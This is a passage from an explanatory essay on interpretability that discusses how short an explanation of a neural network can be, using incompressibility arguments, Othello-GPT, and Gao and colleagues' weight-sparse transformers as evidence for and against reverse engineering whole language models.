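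These targets suit different purposes. Predicting the model's behaviour is enough to decide which sums to check by hand, but repairing a mistake requires knowing more about the mechanism. Confusing the targets can also make a model look simpler than it is, since a short program for addition can usually match Llama's answers without explaining how Llama produces them.

### Why a long explanation doesn't rule out a short one

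Any explanation that works sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Even the full set of weights sets such a limit, which is about 128 billion bits for Llama 3 8B. Finding a 20,000-bit explanation lowers the limit to 20,000 bits, but someone may later find a 2,000-bit explanation.

No general method can show that a network has no shorter description than the best one found so far. Suppose a program could calculate the length of the shortest description of any network. A second, short program could use the first to go through all possible networks in order and print the first network that can't be described in under a million bits. But the two programs together would describe that network, and they could easily take less than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The proof allows descriptions in any programming language and with any running time. If researchers limited both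 the length and the running time, they could in principle try every description, but there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, which is far too many to try in practice.

Most random tables lack a short description. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ tables of n bits can be shortened by more than k bits. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. But a trained network is not a random table, so this doesn't show that any particular network is hard to describe.

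Some networks have a short description that doesn't help explain how they work. Othello-GPT learned from random legal games, which a program can generate. A training script with the right random seeds could therefore reproduce all of its weights on hardware that repeats every calculation exactly. The script would be far shorter than the weights, but predicting a move from it would require training the network again. A useful explanation has to be quick to apply as well as short.

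### What could make a long explanation likely

A faithful explanation of stored facts has a minimum length. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 10,000 people. Each birthday carries about 8.5 bits of information, so if the dates are independent, any description that reproduces the model's answers needs at least about 85,000 bits on average. For addition, by contrast, all the right answers follow from a short rule, so a long explanation could be necessary only for the model's mistakes or for the particular way it calculates.

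In that case, evidence has to come from failed attempts to find a pattern. Researchers could fit one formula to half of the neurons in an ensemble and use it to describe the other half. If describing each new neuron still took almost as many bits as it would without the formula, the neurons probably share no pattern of that form. The failure would be more convincing if the same search succeeded on a network with a known pattern, such as a transformer compiled from a program.

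Training the same model several times with different random seeds would also help. If one formula described part of the mechanism in every copy but the corrections differed, the formula would capture what the task and training produce in every run, while the corrections would look like accidents of individual runs. Such accidents may have no useful explanation shorter than a list. This result would not prove that the list is as short as possible, but it would make further searching less promising.

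### What optimists and pessimists infer

Gao and colleagues give reasons for both optimism and pessimism about reverse engineering a whole language model. On the optimistic side, making their sparse models larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved the models' predictions and simplified their circuits. They also think transformers of all sizes might learn some of the same basic circuits. If so, researchers could study sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a large model from 2020, to learn what to look for in the most advanced models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many individual non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained on their own, which is not true of the dense models it examines.

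This argument depends on a link between sparse and dense models, and the evidence for that link is preliminary. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activity between them. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. Dense models also failed on long lists, but different mechanisms could cause the same failure.

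One reason for pessimism is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect explanations of complex behaviour to be extremely large. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

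The sparse models are far too large to read in full. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, recording each non-zero weight takes about 11 bits for its position and 16 for its value, so 10 million of them take about 270 million bits. A single task may use only a dozen nodes, so a reader could study one task at a time. But Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Explaining a whole model this way would be feasible only if software did most of the analysis or if many tasks used the same parts.

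The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a model people need to explain. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart of an advanced model only on a narrow set of important prompts, such as those involving deception or refusal. This explanation could be much shorter than one of the whole model, but researchers would have to test separately whether it holds on other prompts.
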